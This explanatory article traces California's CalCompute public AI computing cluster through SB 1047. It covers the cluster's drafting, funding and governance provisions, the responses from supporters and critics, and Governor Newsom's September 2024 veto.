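# CalCompute in California's SB 1047: the 2024 plan for a public AI computing cluster and its veto

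## SB 1047 and the first design for CalCompute, February to June 2024

CalCompute is a proposal for a publicly owned computing cluster in California, where university researchers, startups and community groups could build and study artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed it in September 2023 and wrote it into Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. SB 1047 drew attention mainly for the safety duties it would have placed on developers of the largest AI models, and CalCompute took up one section near the end. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. By then legislators had given the design work to an appointed consortium. Supporters and critics had made most of their arguments about a public cluster by June.

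### Compute and its price

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large model needs thousands of them working together for weeks or months. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step. Wiener estimated that the largest models trained so far had used about 10^25 FLOP, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. A model using ten times as much compute would cost over $100 million to train.

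*Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a September 2023 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reported that the cost of the most advanced systems had risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. It cited analyses in which the compute used for the largest systems doubled about every 3.4 months for much of the preceding decade.

Few universities could match the computing power of large companies. Judiciary Committee staff quoted a March 2024 Washington Post report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all of its work. The ratio of roughly 5,000 to one overstates the gap because it compares a whole company's plans with one research group's supply. The same report included stronger evidence. Companies produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while academics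 produced three. Nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates ended up in industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. Scholars who needed a lot of computing power often worked with company employees to get it, and researchers told the Post that this imbalance was pushing them to tailor their work to commercial uses.

A public cluster is meant to change who gets access to computing. A public body owns the linked machines, which approved users reach over a network, and it can allocate time on criteria other than ability to pay. In commerce, "public cloud" means a service that a company sells to anyone. Wiener's office said Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud was the model for CalCompute. A commentary in CalMatters (2025), a Sacramento news site, compared CalCompute with New York's $400 million Empire AI, which works through a consortium of universities, and Britain's AI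 Research Resource.

### The bill around CalCompute

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, on 7 February 2024. Three outside groups co-sponsored it, which in Sacramento means that they publicly backed the bill and helped promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth organisation Encode Justice argued for it mainly by citing the dangers of advanced AI. Economic Security California Action supported it out of concern about market concentration.

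The safety duties applied to developers of a "covered model", initially defined as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one of similar performance. Wiener said no model that large existed yet. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not exclude this could still train the model, but only with cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology, would review developers' certifications and issue guidance, and the Attorney General could sue.

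The bill also set rules for the commercial compute market. It required operators of very large clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Both these operators and developers selling access to covered models had to publish uniform prices and avoid discriminating among buyers. Economic Security California Action defended the pricing rule with much the same argument it made for CalCompute, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models and could favour some competitors over others. By 20 March Wiener had added an exception that let cluster operators give universities and public bodies free or cheaper access.

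### Section 11547.7, step by step

The CalCompute section, 11547.7 of the Government Code, filled less than two printed pages. The Department of Technology would commission consultants "to create a public cloud computing cluster, to be known as CalCompute". The cluster's "primary focus" would be research into the safe and secure deployment of large-scale AI models and "fostering equitable innovation". It had to include a fully owned and hosted cloud platform, people to operate and maintain it, and people to train and support its users. The words "fully owned and hosted" seem to rule out the cheaper option of the state buying researchers credit with a commercial provider.

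Among the consultants there had to be people from public universities and the national laboratories, and from whichever professional bodies and private companies had a relevant stake. They had to work seven matters into their plan:

1. the existing market for cloud platforms, including the dominant providers, their relative compute power, costs and pricing models, with recommendations on CalCompute's scope;
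2. the process for forming partnerships to build and maintain the infrastructure;
3. a framework for use, including how to decide which projects to support and what resources and services to give them;
4. a process for judging which uses were appropriate and what effects they might have downstream, including how to reduce harms in deployment;
5. the computing capability, data and expertise already in California that could help in a security, health or natural disaster emergency;
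6. the state's investment in training technology workers, including degree programmes at its public universities and community colleges;
7. a process for evaluating whether CalCompute would help to keep technology professionals in public employment.

The section reads more like a feasibility study than a construction order. Its opening words required the department to have a cluster created, but the first item the consultants had to investigate included the cluster's scope. Wiener's draft set no size, site or deadline, and no rule on who could apply. Startups are mentioned in the bill's opening findings, alongside academic researchers, but not in this section. The mention of community groups comes from Wiener's press release.

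Each year the department would send the Legislature the consultants' progress report. It could pay for the work from the annual state budget and from private donations, grants and local funds. But the section would become operative only once a budget act authorized spending state money on it (an appropriation), and SB 1047 itself contained no appropriation. Donors therefore could not have started the project on their own, because the department's authority to accept their money for CalCompute also depended on that appropriation. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2024), dated 20 May, lists Wiener as chair of the full budget committee, which made him unusually well placed to ask for the money.

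### The sponsors' case for public compute

Senator Scott Wiener's office launched the bill with a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Wiener claimed that CalCompute would help California's AI industry grow by letting more people take part, and that wider participation would "help align large-scale AI systems with the values and needs of California communities". He did not explain how. Presumably people outside the big companies would choose different problems to work on, though those companies would still make the commercial models that most Californians use.

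Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, argued in the group's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024) that people with ideas for the next breakthrough in science or medicine lacked the tools to pursue them. Olle also argued that AI built to serve the public could not rely on the business practices that corporations had used to amass power and profit.

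Olle took the argument further before a Senate committee on 23 April, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Olle said that computing capacity does more than anything else to enable or limit AI development, and that a handful of companies control it. Those companies decide who uses it and therefore what gets created, Olle argued, so the most advanced research mainly serves their profits. Olle said public compute would let academics build large systems that benefit people broadly, even if those systems aren't easily profitable. Olle cited California's investment in stem cell research and the publicly funded laboratories at Livermore and Berkeley as precedents.

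The gap in computing power was hard to dispute in 2024, but whether CalCompute could close it depended on its size. Olle repeated the comparison of 350,000 chips with 68, but neither Olle's testimony nor the two launch releases included a number of chips for CalCompute or an estimate of their cost. A few thousand GPUs would transform what a university group could attempt, but would still be far too few to train a covered model in a reasonable time. When the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, Economic Security California Action (2024) described CalCompute as a way to provide "access to AI systems" for researchers and startups without "hundreds of millions to invest". Providing access to AI systems is a looser goal than providing the capacity to build them, and would cost much less.

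### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter

On 26 March 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a San Francisco non-profit that works on digital civil liberties, wrote to Tom Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The foundation said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it to remove, in effect, everything except CalCompute.

Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, devoted most of it to the rest of the bill. Tsukayama argued that preventing catastrophe, promoting competition and making developers responsible were too much for one bill, and that vague rules would favor the companies with the most money to spend on compliance. Tsukayama also argued that focusing on distant catastrophe drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The definition of a safety incident depended on a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but the bill defined neither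 "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". The list of hazardous capabilities ended with other threats of "comparable severity" but did not specify who would compare them or how.

Tsukayama also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations proved wrong, since developers cannot control what people do with a released model. The letter borrowed an example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who study the limits of AI. A phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious web page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. The letter also raised a privacy objection, that cluster operators would have to keep customer records for seven years and give them to the state on request. Together with the shutdown requirement, it argued, this could let the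 government interfere with legal work. Tsukayama probably overstated the criminal risk. It came from a duty to certify under penalty of perjury, and a developer commits perjury only by swearing to something it knows is false, not by making a wrong forecast.

The foundation viewed CalCompute more favorably, though with less enthusiasm than its request suggests. It applauded the goals of competition and fairness and said it "does not oppose" a public cluster as a counterbalance to private enterprise. "Created thoughtfully", it said, such a cluster could let California set high standards for reducing harm, protecting privacy and promoting innovation, and could open up a market that only large companies could afford to enter. But it said the state had to be willing to fund the project fully and had to keep the cluster from becoming beholden, "through contracts or other secretive agreements",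 to the companies it was meant to compete with. Tsukayama encouraged Wiener to include channels in the bill for continuing public input, to guard against industry capture.

The section as introduced met neither condition. It guaranteed no money, put no limits on private donors, and let companies join the consultants who would analyse the dominant cloud providers. Full independence was probably out of reach. Even a generously funded cluster would have to buy chips, most likely from Nvidia, which Olle had named among the six giants behind a web of AI partnerships. It was more realistic to demand that contracts with such companies be open than to rule them out.

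The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that backed SB 1047 on safety grounds, saw the same weakness in the donations clause. It told the committee that the likely donors were the companies the bill would regulate, and that dependence on their money could lead to regulatory capture. The institute wanted limits on donors' influence and wanted the project to use public money first where possible. The concern was especially relevant to the bill as introduced, because the Department of Technology would have housed both the cluster and the Frontier Model Division, and so would have taken gifts from companies it also oversaw. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that Wiener add transparency and accountability measures to keep the larger industry from co-opting the project.

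### What Wiener changed by June

Neither Wiener nor the sponsors appear to have answered the foundation's letter in public. The later drafts did not include its main request, but they made some concessions on detail. The amendments Wiener listed on 23 April all concerned the safety rules and their enforcement, and one clarified what counted as a safety incident. By 18 June, when the bill came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), the "sustained sequence" wording had been removed, but the catch-all about comparable severity remained.

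There was a political case for a bill about CalCompute alone. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that fought SB 1047, commended the inclusion of the cluster, and Senator Steve Padilla was carrying a separate bill, SB 893, for a state AI research hub. But narrowing SB 1047 to the cluster would have removed what two of its three co-sponsors chiefly wanted. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, who testified right after Olle in April, did not mention the cluster. A narrower bill would also still have needed an appropriation to pay for any computers.

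The CalCompute section had barely changed by June. It still directed the Department of Technology to commission consultants, listed the same seven matters to consider, and allowed private donations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was still listed as "support if amended", now alongside the group Oakland Privacy. However, Wiener had agreed to work with the Assembly committee on placing CalCompute in California's university system, as his 2023 outline had proposed.

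## The text the Legislature passed: governance and funding

Wiener promised to move CalCompute, but the bill's text did not include the change until two months later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the hearing on 18 June, lists the move among six matters on which Wiener agreed to keep working. The committee's own amendments moved the Frontier Model Division from the Department of Technology to its parent body, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), but did not move CalCompute. The cluster was still the department's responsibility in the text of 3 July, two rounds of amendments later. That text included universities as a source of consultants and trained workers, not as the cluster's home.

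### The rewrite of 19 August

The amendments of 19 August 2024 replaced the Department of Technology and its consultants with a consortium within GovOps that would develop "a framework for the creation of a public cloud computing cluster". CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page that collects the bill's digests and committee analyses, shows this change in the official digest, marked up against the July version. The last amendments, three days later, did not change the digest's account of CalCompute.

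Wiener's promise explains why the new text favoured a university, but not why it replaced an instruction to create a cluster with a plan for one. The reason was probably cost. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which copies the official bill history, shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state significant money, on 7 August. On 15 August the committee released it by 11 votes to 3, subject to amendments, and the new text followed four days later.

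Committee staff had by then published the Department of Technology's own estimate for CalCompute:

| Item | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Department staff | $508,000 (two temporary posts) | $3.7 million (16 additional posts) |
| External consultants | $6 million | $3 million |
| Generative AI training for state employees | $1 million | $700,000 |
| Total | about $7.5 million | about $7.4 million |

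The estimate includes no money for chips, a building or electricity, although staff presented these as the costs to "establish and operate" CalCompute. Consultants account for four-fifths of the first year's money. The department expected to rely on outside help because, it said, private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times a public salary, plus bonuses and equity. It warned that the consultants might cost more if the state underfunded training for its own employees.

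The Frontier Model Division and its board would have cost GovOps another $5 million to $10 million a year. Alongside these costs, staff cited a warning from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, that the state's General Fund faced a structural deficit in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years.

After 19 August the dollar figures for CalCompute disappeared. The Assembly floor analyses on the CalMatters page mention only a "potentially significant" cost pressure, the Legislature's term for spending that a law makes likely without requiring it. Neither analysis gives a reason for the consortium, but the committee was presumably looking for savings. It had just read estimates of $12.5 million to $17.5 million a year for CalCompute and the Frontier Model Division together, and the same amendments abolished the division. Handing the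 design to an appointed group also put off the question of the cluster's price, which the group then had to work out. No dollar estimate for the redesigned section appeared until 2025, when the section returned in SB 53.

No version of the bill specified the cluster's size or price. For comparison, New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities, is a $400 million project. That total is more than fifty times the department's first-year figure, which covers only one year of salaries and fees, but even ten years at the department's rate would have come to only about $74 million.

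The bill's thresholds pair 10^26 operations of training compute with a cost of $100 million. By a rough estimate, even if the department had hired nobody and spent its whole first-year budget of $7.5 million on compute, it could have rented only about 7.5 × 10^24 operations at that price. That is three-quarters of what Wiener estimated the largest models had used in training by early 2024.

### A framework instead of a cluster

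The enrolled bill, the final text both houses passed and sent to the governor, puts CalCompute in section 11547.6.1 of the Government Code. The section's first clause creates the consortium and assigns it one product, the framework. Once the consortium delivered the framework, the section required nothing more of anyone. The Legislature would have had to decide separately whether to build the cluster and how to pay for it. Assembly staff described this fairly when they wrote that the bill "lays the groundwork" for a public cluster. In a statement in the same analysis, Wiener still promised growth for the AI industry "by establishing CalCompute".

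The cluster's purpose also changed. Until August, its primary focus included research into the safe and secure deployment of large-scale AI models. The enrolled bill instead calls for a framework to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", at a minimum by fostering research and innovation that benefit the public and by expanding access to computing resources. Listing safety as one of four qualities would have suited a startup, or a university laboratory working on crop disease, because neither would have had to present its project as safety research. The change also loosened the link between CalCompute and the rest of SB 1047.

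The consortium had to make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible", so the bill preferred the university as host without requiring it. The drafters may have had little choice, since California's constitution gives the university's regents wide independence from the Legislature. The enrolled section names only the University of California as a host, while the June commitment referred to "California's university system", which could have included the separate California State University.

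The final bill kept the first draft's description of the cluster as an owned and hosted platform with staff to run it and help its users. The section doesn't specify who would own the platform, though the natural reading seems to be the university or the state.

The consortium's report was due on 1 January 2026, and GovOps would submit it to the Legislature. It had to contain seven elements:

1. a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing infrastructure already in California;
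2. an analysis of what it would cost the state to build and maintain CalCompute, with recommendations on possible sources of funding;
3. recommendations for CalCompute's governance and ongoing operation;
4. recommended rules for its use, including a process for choosing which users and projects to support;
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with recommendations for equitable ways to strengthen it and a role for CalCompute in doing so;
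6. a detailed description of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licensing agreements with nongovernmental bodies, including technology companies;
7. recommendations on how to give priority to the current public sector workforce in creating and managing the cluster.

This list is better than the one the consultants had. The July version required an estimate of the cost of cloud platforms as part of a market analysis, but it did not directly require an account of what CalCompute would cost California or who would govern it. The new list omits three older items: the comparison of the dominant cloud providers' computing power and prices, the process for judging downstream harms, and the study of computing resources for emergencies. Omitting the harms process is a little odd in a bill about AI safety, although the consortium could have covered it under the rules for use.

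The sixth element partly addresses the Electronic Frontier Foundation's worry about secretive agreements with industry. The consortium had to describe any proposed deal in detail and show that it complied with the clauses on the university and on the owned platform. A company could still have supplied equipment or software, but a framework that only bought researchers credit on Amazon's cloud would not have complied. But the requirement covered only deals proposed in the report, and the section contains no rule on publishing contracts signed later.

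The seventh element, on how to make the most of existing public employees, is somewhat at odds with the department's August estimate. Less than two weeks before the bill was amended, the department had told the Appropriations Committee that it couldn't compete for AI specialists and would need consultants. The redraft was generally good for labour. Unions gained a category of membership on the consortium, and a separate clause required the consortium to follow all relevant labour and workforce laws and standards.

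### Fourteen seats

The consortium was to have 14 members. The Secretary of Government Operations, who heads GovOps, would select eight. The President pro Tempore of the Senate and the Speaker of the Assembly, the leaders of the two houses, would select three each. The governor appoints the secretary, so the governor's administration would have chosen a majority of the consortium, and the two legislative leaders acting together could not have outvoted it. (The section has no voting rule, but a simple majority is the obvious assumption.)

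The appointing officials had to choose from five categories:

- representatives of the University of California, other public and private academic research institutions, and national laboratories;
- representatives of labour organisations whose workers the project would affect;
- representatives of stakeholder groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists, consumer rights advocates and other public interest advocates;
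- experts in technology and AI, to provide technical assistance;
- staff from other relevant state departments and agencies, "as necessary".

The enrolled bill sets no quota for any category of member. Its instruction to select members "from among all of the following" might mean at least one from each category, but it could equally describe a single pool of eligible people. Under the second reading, the secretary could have filled all eight seats with state employees or university administrators. The section also does not reserve any category for a particular appointing official.

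Neither startups nor AI companies have their own category in the passed bill, although its opening findings still name startups and academic researchers as the people who need access to compute. The July version had included private sector stakeholders among the consultants. Under the passed bill, a company engineer could still have joined as a technical expert.

The bill placed more requirements on the Board of Frontier Models, the nine-member body that would approve rules for the largest AI models, than on the consortium. Each of the governor's five appointees to the board needed Senate confirmation and a specific background, such as membership of the open-source community or expertise in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No board member could have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated, or serve for more than eight consecutive years. The consortium's section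 has no confirmation step, terms of office or conflict-of-interest rule of its own. Some of these omissions are reasonable for a group that was to write one report, but a conflict-of-interest rule would still have been worth having, because the report could have recommended contracts worth many millions of dollars to companies that the consortium's technical experts might work for.

The section also doesn't provide the channels for public input that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had requested. California's open-meetings law generally covers multi-member state bodies created by statute, so the consortium would probably have had to meet in public anyway.

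### Where the money could come from

SB 1047 still appropriated no money, and the CalCompute section would still take effect only once a budget act funded it. Until then, the secretary could not have convened the 14 members under the section to start work.

The July text let the Department of Technology take private donations, grants and local funds. The enrolled bill authorised only private donations, and only the University of California could receive them, if it became the host. This eases the concern that one department would both oversee AI developers and take their gifts, because the oversight board sat within GovOps and the gifts would have gone to the university. But the section still put no limit on the size of a gift or on a donor's influence over the cluster, and it gave no indication that public money should come first. Since the university regularly raises private money, the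 clause may have added little to what it could already do.

Developers' fees could not have funded CalCompute. The introduced bill had created a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund to hold the fees that the division charged. Under the text of 3 July, the division could charge no more than the reasonable cost of administering "this section", meaning section 11547.6, which set up the division and its board. Money in the fund could be used only for that section's purposes, and only after an appropriation. CalCompute was in the next section, 11547.7, so the money could not be spent on it.

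There was probably a legal reason for keeping them apart. In California, a regulatory charge that raises more than the cost of regulating can count as a tax. A tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in each house, while SB 1047 needed only a majority. The August amendments removed the fees, the fund and the division, which left the annual state budget as the only source of money to start the project.

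### Six months to write a plan

Because of the budget calendar, the appropriation condition was more restrictive than it looks. The 2024–25 budget was already in force when the August amendments created the consortium. If the governor had signed SB 1047, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, but the next regular budget would not have begun until 1 July 2025, six months before the report was due.

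In those six months, three officials had to select 14 people. The members then had to survey the state's cloud infrastructure, negotiate with the University of California, decide how large a cluster to recommend, and estimate its cost. The officials could have identified candidates informally beforehand, and the Legislature could have amended the budget partway through the year, which would have given the consortium up to twelve months. But the General Fund was in deficit, so an early start for a new computing project seems unlikely.

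The drafters set a fixed date for the report instead of tying the deadline to the appropriation, for example by requiring the report within a year of funding. If the money had arrived in the 2026–27 budget, the consortium would have formed six months after its report was due. The section set no penalty for a late report, so GovOps would probably have missed the date or submitted a thin report.

### The final votes

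The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's copy of the bill history. Press reports gave other totals for the Assembly, probably because its members can add or change votes after a roll call if the result stays the same.

Opposition had grown over the summer. In May only one senator had voted against the bill. In the Assembly, the CalMatters page lists 15 members with no recorded vote on 28 August, three of whom had supported the bill in committee. Jacqui Irwin voted against it on the floor after voting for it in the privacy committee. These were votes on the whole bill, so they are poor evidence of what legislators thought of CalCompute. The Legislature sent the bill to Governor Newsom on 9 September.

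## The veto of September 2024 and its effect on CalCompute

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign SB 1047, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Roll Call (2024) also listed Mozilla, an advocate of open-source software, and eight California Democrats in Congress as opponents. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported it.

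### Opponents who liked CalCompute

No prominent opponent seems to have campaigned against CalCompute itself. The Markup (2024) found that opponents concentrated on the testing requirements and other safety provisions. The R Street Institute's coalition letter of 27 August, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated model development. An *Open Letter* with 228 signatories also requested a veto, warning that the bill would stifle open-source AI. Its first two signatories were professors at Berkeley, a campus of the University of California, which was the bill's preferred host for CalCompute.

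For any company that trained large models, the bill's safety duties were a much more pressing problem than CalCompute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to dislike a public competitor, but by late August the bill contained only a plan for one, with no budget.

Some opponents of the bill explicitly supported the cluster. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August opposing the bill but supporting "some provisions of the bill, like CalCompute research" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Twelve days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that they would support the CalCompute provisions, "although funding sources for the measure remain unclear" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). This fair point about funding was about as close as any leading opponent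 came to criticising CalCompute.

This goodwill didn't help CalCompute, because Lofgren still wanted the whole bill stopped. Her statement on the day of the veto, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), praised Newsom's decision and didn't mention the cluster.

### Li's argument about academic research

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, raised the objection that most directly concerned CalCompute's intended users. She argued in a Fortune opinion piece on 6 August that the bill would cripple academic AI (Li, 2024, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*).

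Li argued that SB 1047 would harm universities, where computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The bill required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Li predicted that programmers who feared losing the software they had built on would write and share less code, and that this would most hurt students and researchers, who already had far less data and computing power than the big companies. Li also objected that the bill made a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it, which would push developers to act defensively.

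Li made a second argument about the cost threshold. Li conceded that university models cost well below $100 million, but argued that they would come under the bill if governments rebalanced investment between the private and public sectors. Li wanted that rebalancing, and wrote that "we should be doubling down on public-sector AI investment". The piece does not mention that SB 1047 proposed a public cluster, which is odd because Li's own institute had developed the National Research Cloud proposal on which Wiener's office said it had modelled CalCompute.

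Wiener does not appear to have answered Li directly. But Lofgren's letter had raised the same complaints about shutdown and open models, and Wiener (2024) answered them on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Wiener wrote that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, so it ended once a developer had released a model openly. He added that the $100 million threshold excluded the vast majority of developers, and cited CalCompute as evidence that the bill pursued innovation as well as safety. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, made the same point about shutdown in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li.

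Wiener was right about the shutdown duty. The copy of the final bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) limits it to training runs and to models "controlled by a developer". Li had a better case on liability, which Wiener's letter did not address. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified copies of it would cause critical harm. A company could have responded by keeping its largest models closed, which would have left universities with less to study. Wiener's partial answer, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) described it, was that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further, would take on a developer's duties.

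The worry about the threshold was more remote, because a single $100 million training run would use up a quarter of the budget of New York's Empire AI, and nobody had proposed a CalCompute nearly large enough to make such runs routine. The University of California might not have been covered in any case. The bill imposed its duties on a "person", defined as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization", which seems to exclude public universities but not private ones such as Stanford.

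### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) described SB 1047 as a set of safeguards for developers of large models and for the companies that supply their computing power, together with a new Board of Frontier Models. He did not mention CalCompute, and he referred to computing power only as something to regulate or as a way to decide which models to regulate.

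Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people deployed a system in high-risk settings, relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

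Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two complaints are compatible, because if size is a poor guide to danger, a rule based on size will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. GovOps would have updated the bill's compute threshold every year from 2027, but those updates could not have extended the bill to cheap models, because the statute set a $100 million floor that rose only with inflation.

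Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about actual risks, specifically an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. In the veto message, Newsom cited risk studies already under way at state agencies and the federal AI Safety Institute. Yet Newsom accepted much of Wiener's premise, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

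None of these objections applies to a publicly owned cluster. If anything, the call for evidence supported building one, since researchers outside the companies need computing power to test large models themselves.

### The objection Newsom didn't make

Newsom could have objected to the cost, as he had a week earlier when he vetoed Assembly Bill 1992. That bill would have authorised two state bodies to help develop projects that store carbon in coastal wetlands. In his veto message, reproduced in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 23 September, Newsom sympathised with the aim but rejected the bill because it "creates a new, unfunded program". He added a paragraph, used in many vetoes that month, about staying disciplined with bills whose costs were not in the budget.

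Newsom also objected to unbudgeted costs when he vetoed other bills, including one on AI and one requiring a study. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a compilation dated 8 October, includes his veto of SB 892, Senator Steve Padilla's bill, which would have required the Department of Technology to write a standard for buying automated decision systems. One of his reasons was that the bill would create General Fund costs not included in the 2024 budget. SB 571 would have required a study and a report on wildfire evacuation routes, and Newsom wrote that it needed ongoing funding and belonged in the budget process. On 29 September, the day he vetoed SB 1047, he also gave unbudgeted costs as a reason for rejecting bills on voter registration and construction contracts.

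Newsom's veto message may not have mentioned CalCompute because its section would have cost nothing until a budget act funded it. But Newsom vetoed AB 1919, a school discipline bill that also depended on a future appropriation, because it would still put tens of millions of dollars of pressure on later budgets. More likely, he had already decided to veto SB 1047 over its safety rules and had no need to discuss a minor section. The message therefore isn't evidence that he approved of CalCompute or would have signed a separate CalCompute bill.

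### Why CalCompute fell with the rest

A California governor generally has to accept or reject a bill as a whole. The state constitution makes one exception, the item veto, which lets the governor reduce or remove individual appropriations while signing the rest of a bill. SB 1047 contained no appropriation, so Newsom could not use the item veto on it.

Including money for CalCompute in the bill would not have saved the cluster. Newsom could then have used the item veto to remove its funding and still sign the safety rules, but the constitution gave him no way to reject only the safety rules.

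SB 1047 had a severability clause, which would have kept the rest of the act in force if any provision were "held invalid". If the bill had become law and a court had then struck down the duties on developers, the CalCompute section could have survived under this clause. The clause could not protect CalCompute from the veto, because a vetoed bill never takes effect.

Newsom could have decided on CalCompute separately only if it had been in its own bill. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked Wiener to narrow SB 1047 to CalCompute, which would have had the same effect. That request looks shrewder in hindsight, although the fate of SB 571 suggests that even a modest planning bill could have failed because of its cost.

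### An override that never came to a vote

The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote of the full membership of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes, three more than an override required. It had received 48 votes in the Assembly, so supporters would have needed six more from members who had voted no or had not voted.

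The Legislature was unlikely to override the veto. It had not overridden any governor since around 1980, and some Democrats who had voted for the bill might not have been willing to vote publicly against a Democratic governor.

The Senate, where the bill began, would have had to vote first on overriding the veto. Its list of vetoes included SB 1047 and gave the required vote as 27. But legislators had begun their final recess at the end of August, and the Senate never took up the veto. CalMatters lists the bill as failed, and the last action in its record, dated 29 September, shows consideration of the veto as pending. The two-year session ended on 30 November, after which reviving CalCompute required a new bill.

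### Reactions and the expert group

Senator Scott Wiener's response to the veto was mostly about safety. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, twice describes CalCompute, once as a way to give researchers and startups "low cost access to compute", but his own six-paragraph statement does not mention it. He called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations and said the governor's office should have raised its concerns while there was still time to amend the bill.

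Economic Security California Action, the co-sponsor that had cared most about the cluster, responded with *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Its subtitle named "access to public cloud CalCompute" as one of the two things the bill would have provided. Teri Olle regretted a missed chance to drive innovation "by democratizing access to the technology", but devoted most of the statement to safety and the tech industry's influence.

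In January 2025, Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, an affiliated national group, defended CalCompute more fully. In CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025), Foster urged lawmakers not to let the cluster "die on the vine" and compared it to the Postal Service and public broadband. Foster argued that it would complement private cloud companies rather than replace them, and that a public network could serve entrepreneurs shut out by commercial prices because it would not need to make a profit. Foster did not say how much California should spend.

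Newsom, meanwhile, had asked a different group of experts for advice. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), released with the veto, named three people to help the state develop "workable guardrails": Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million.

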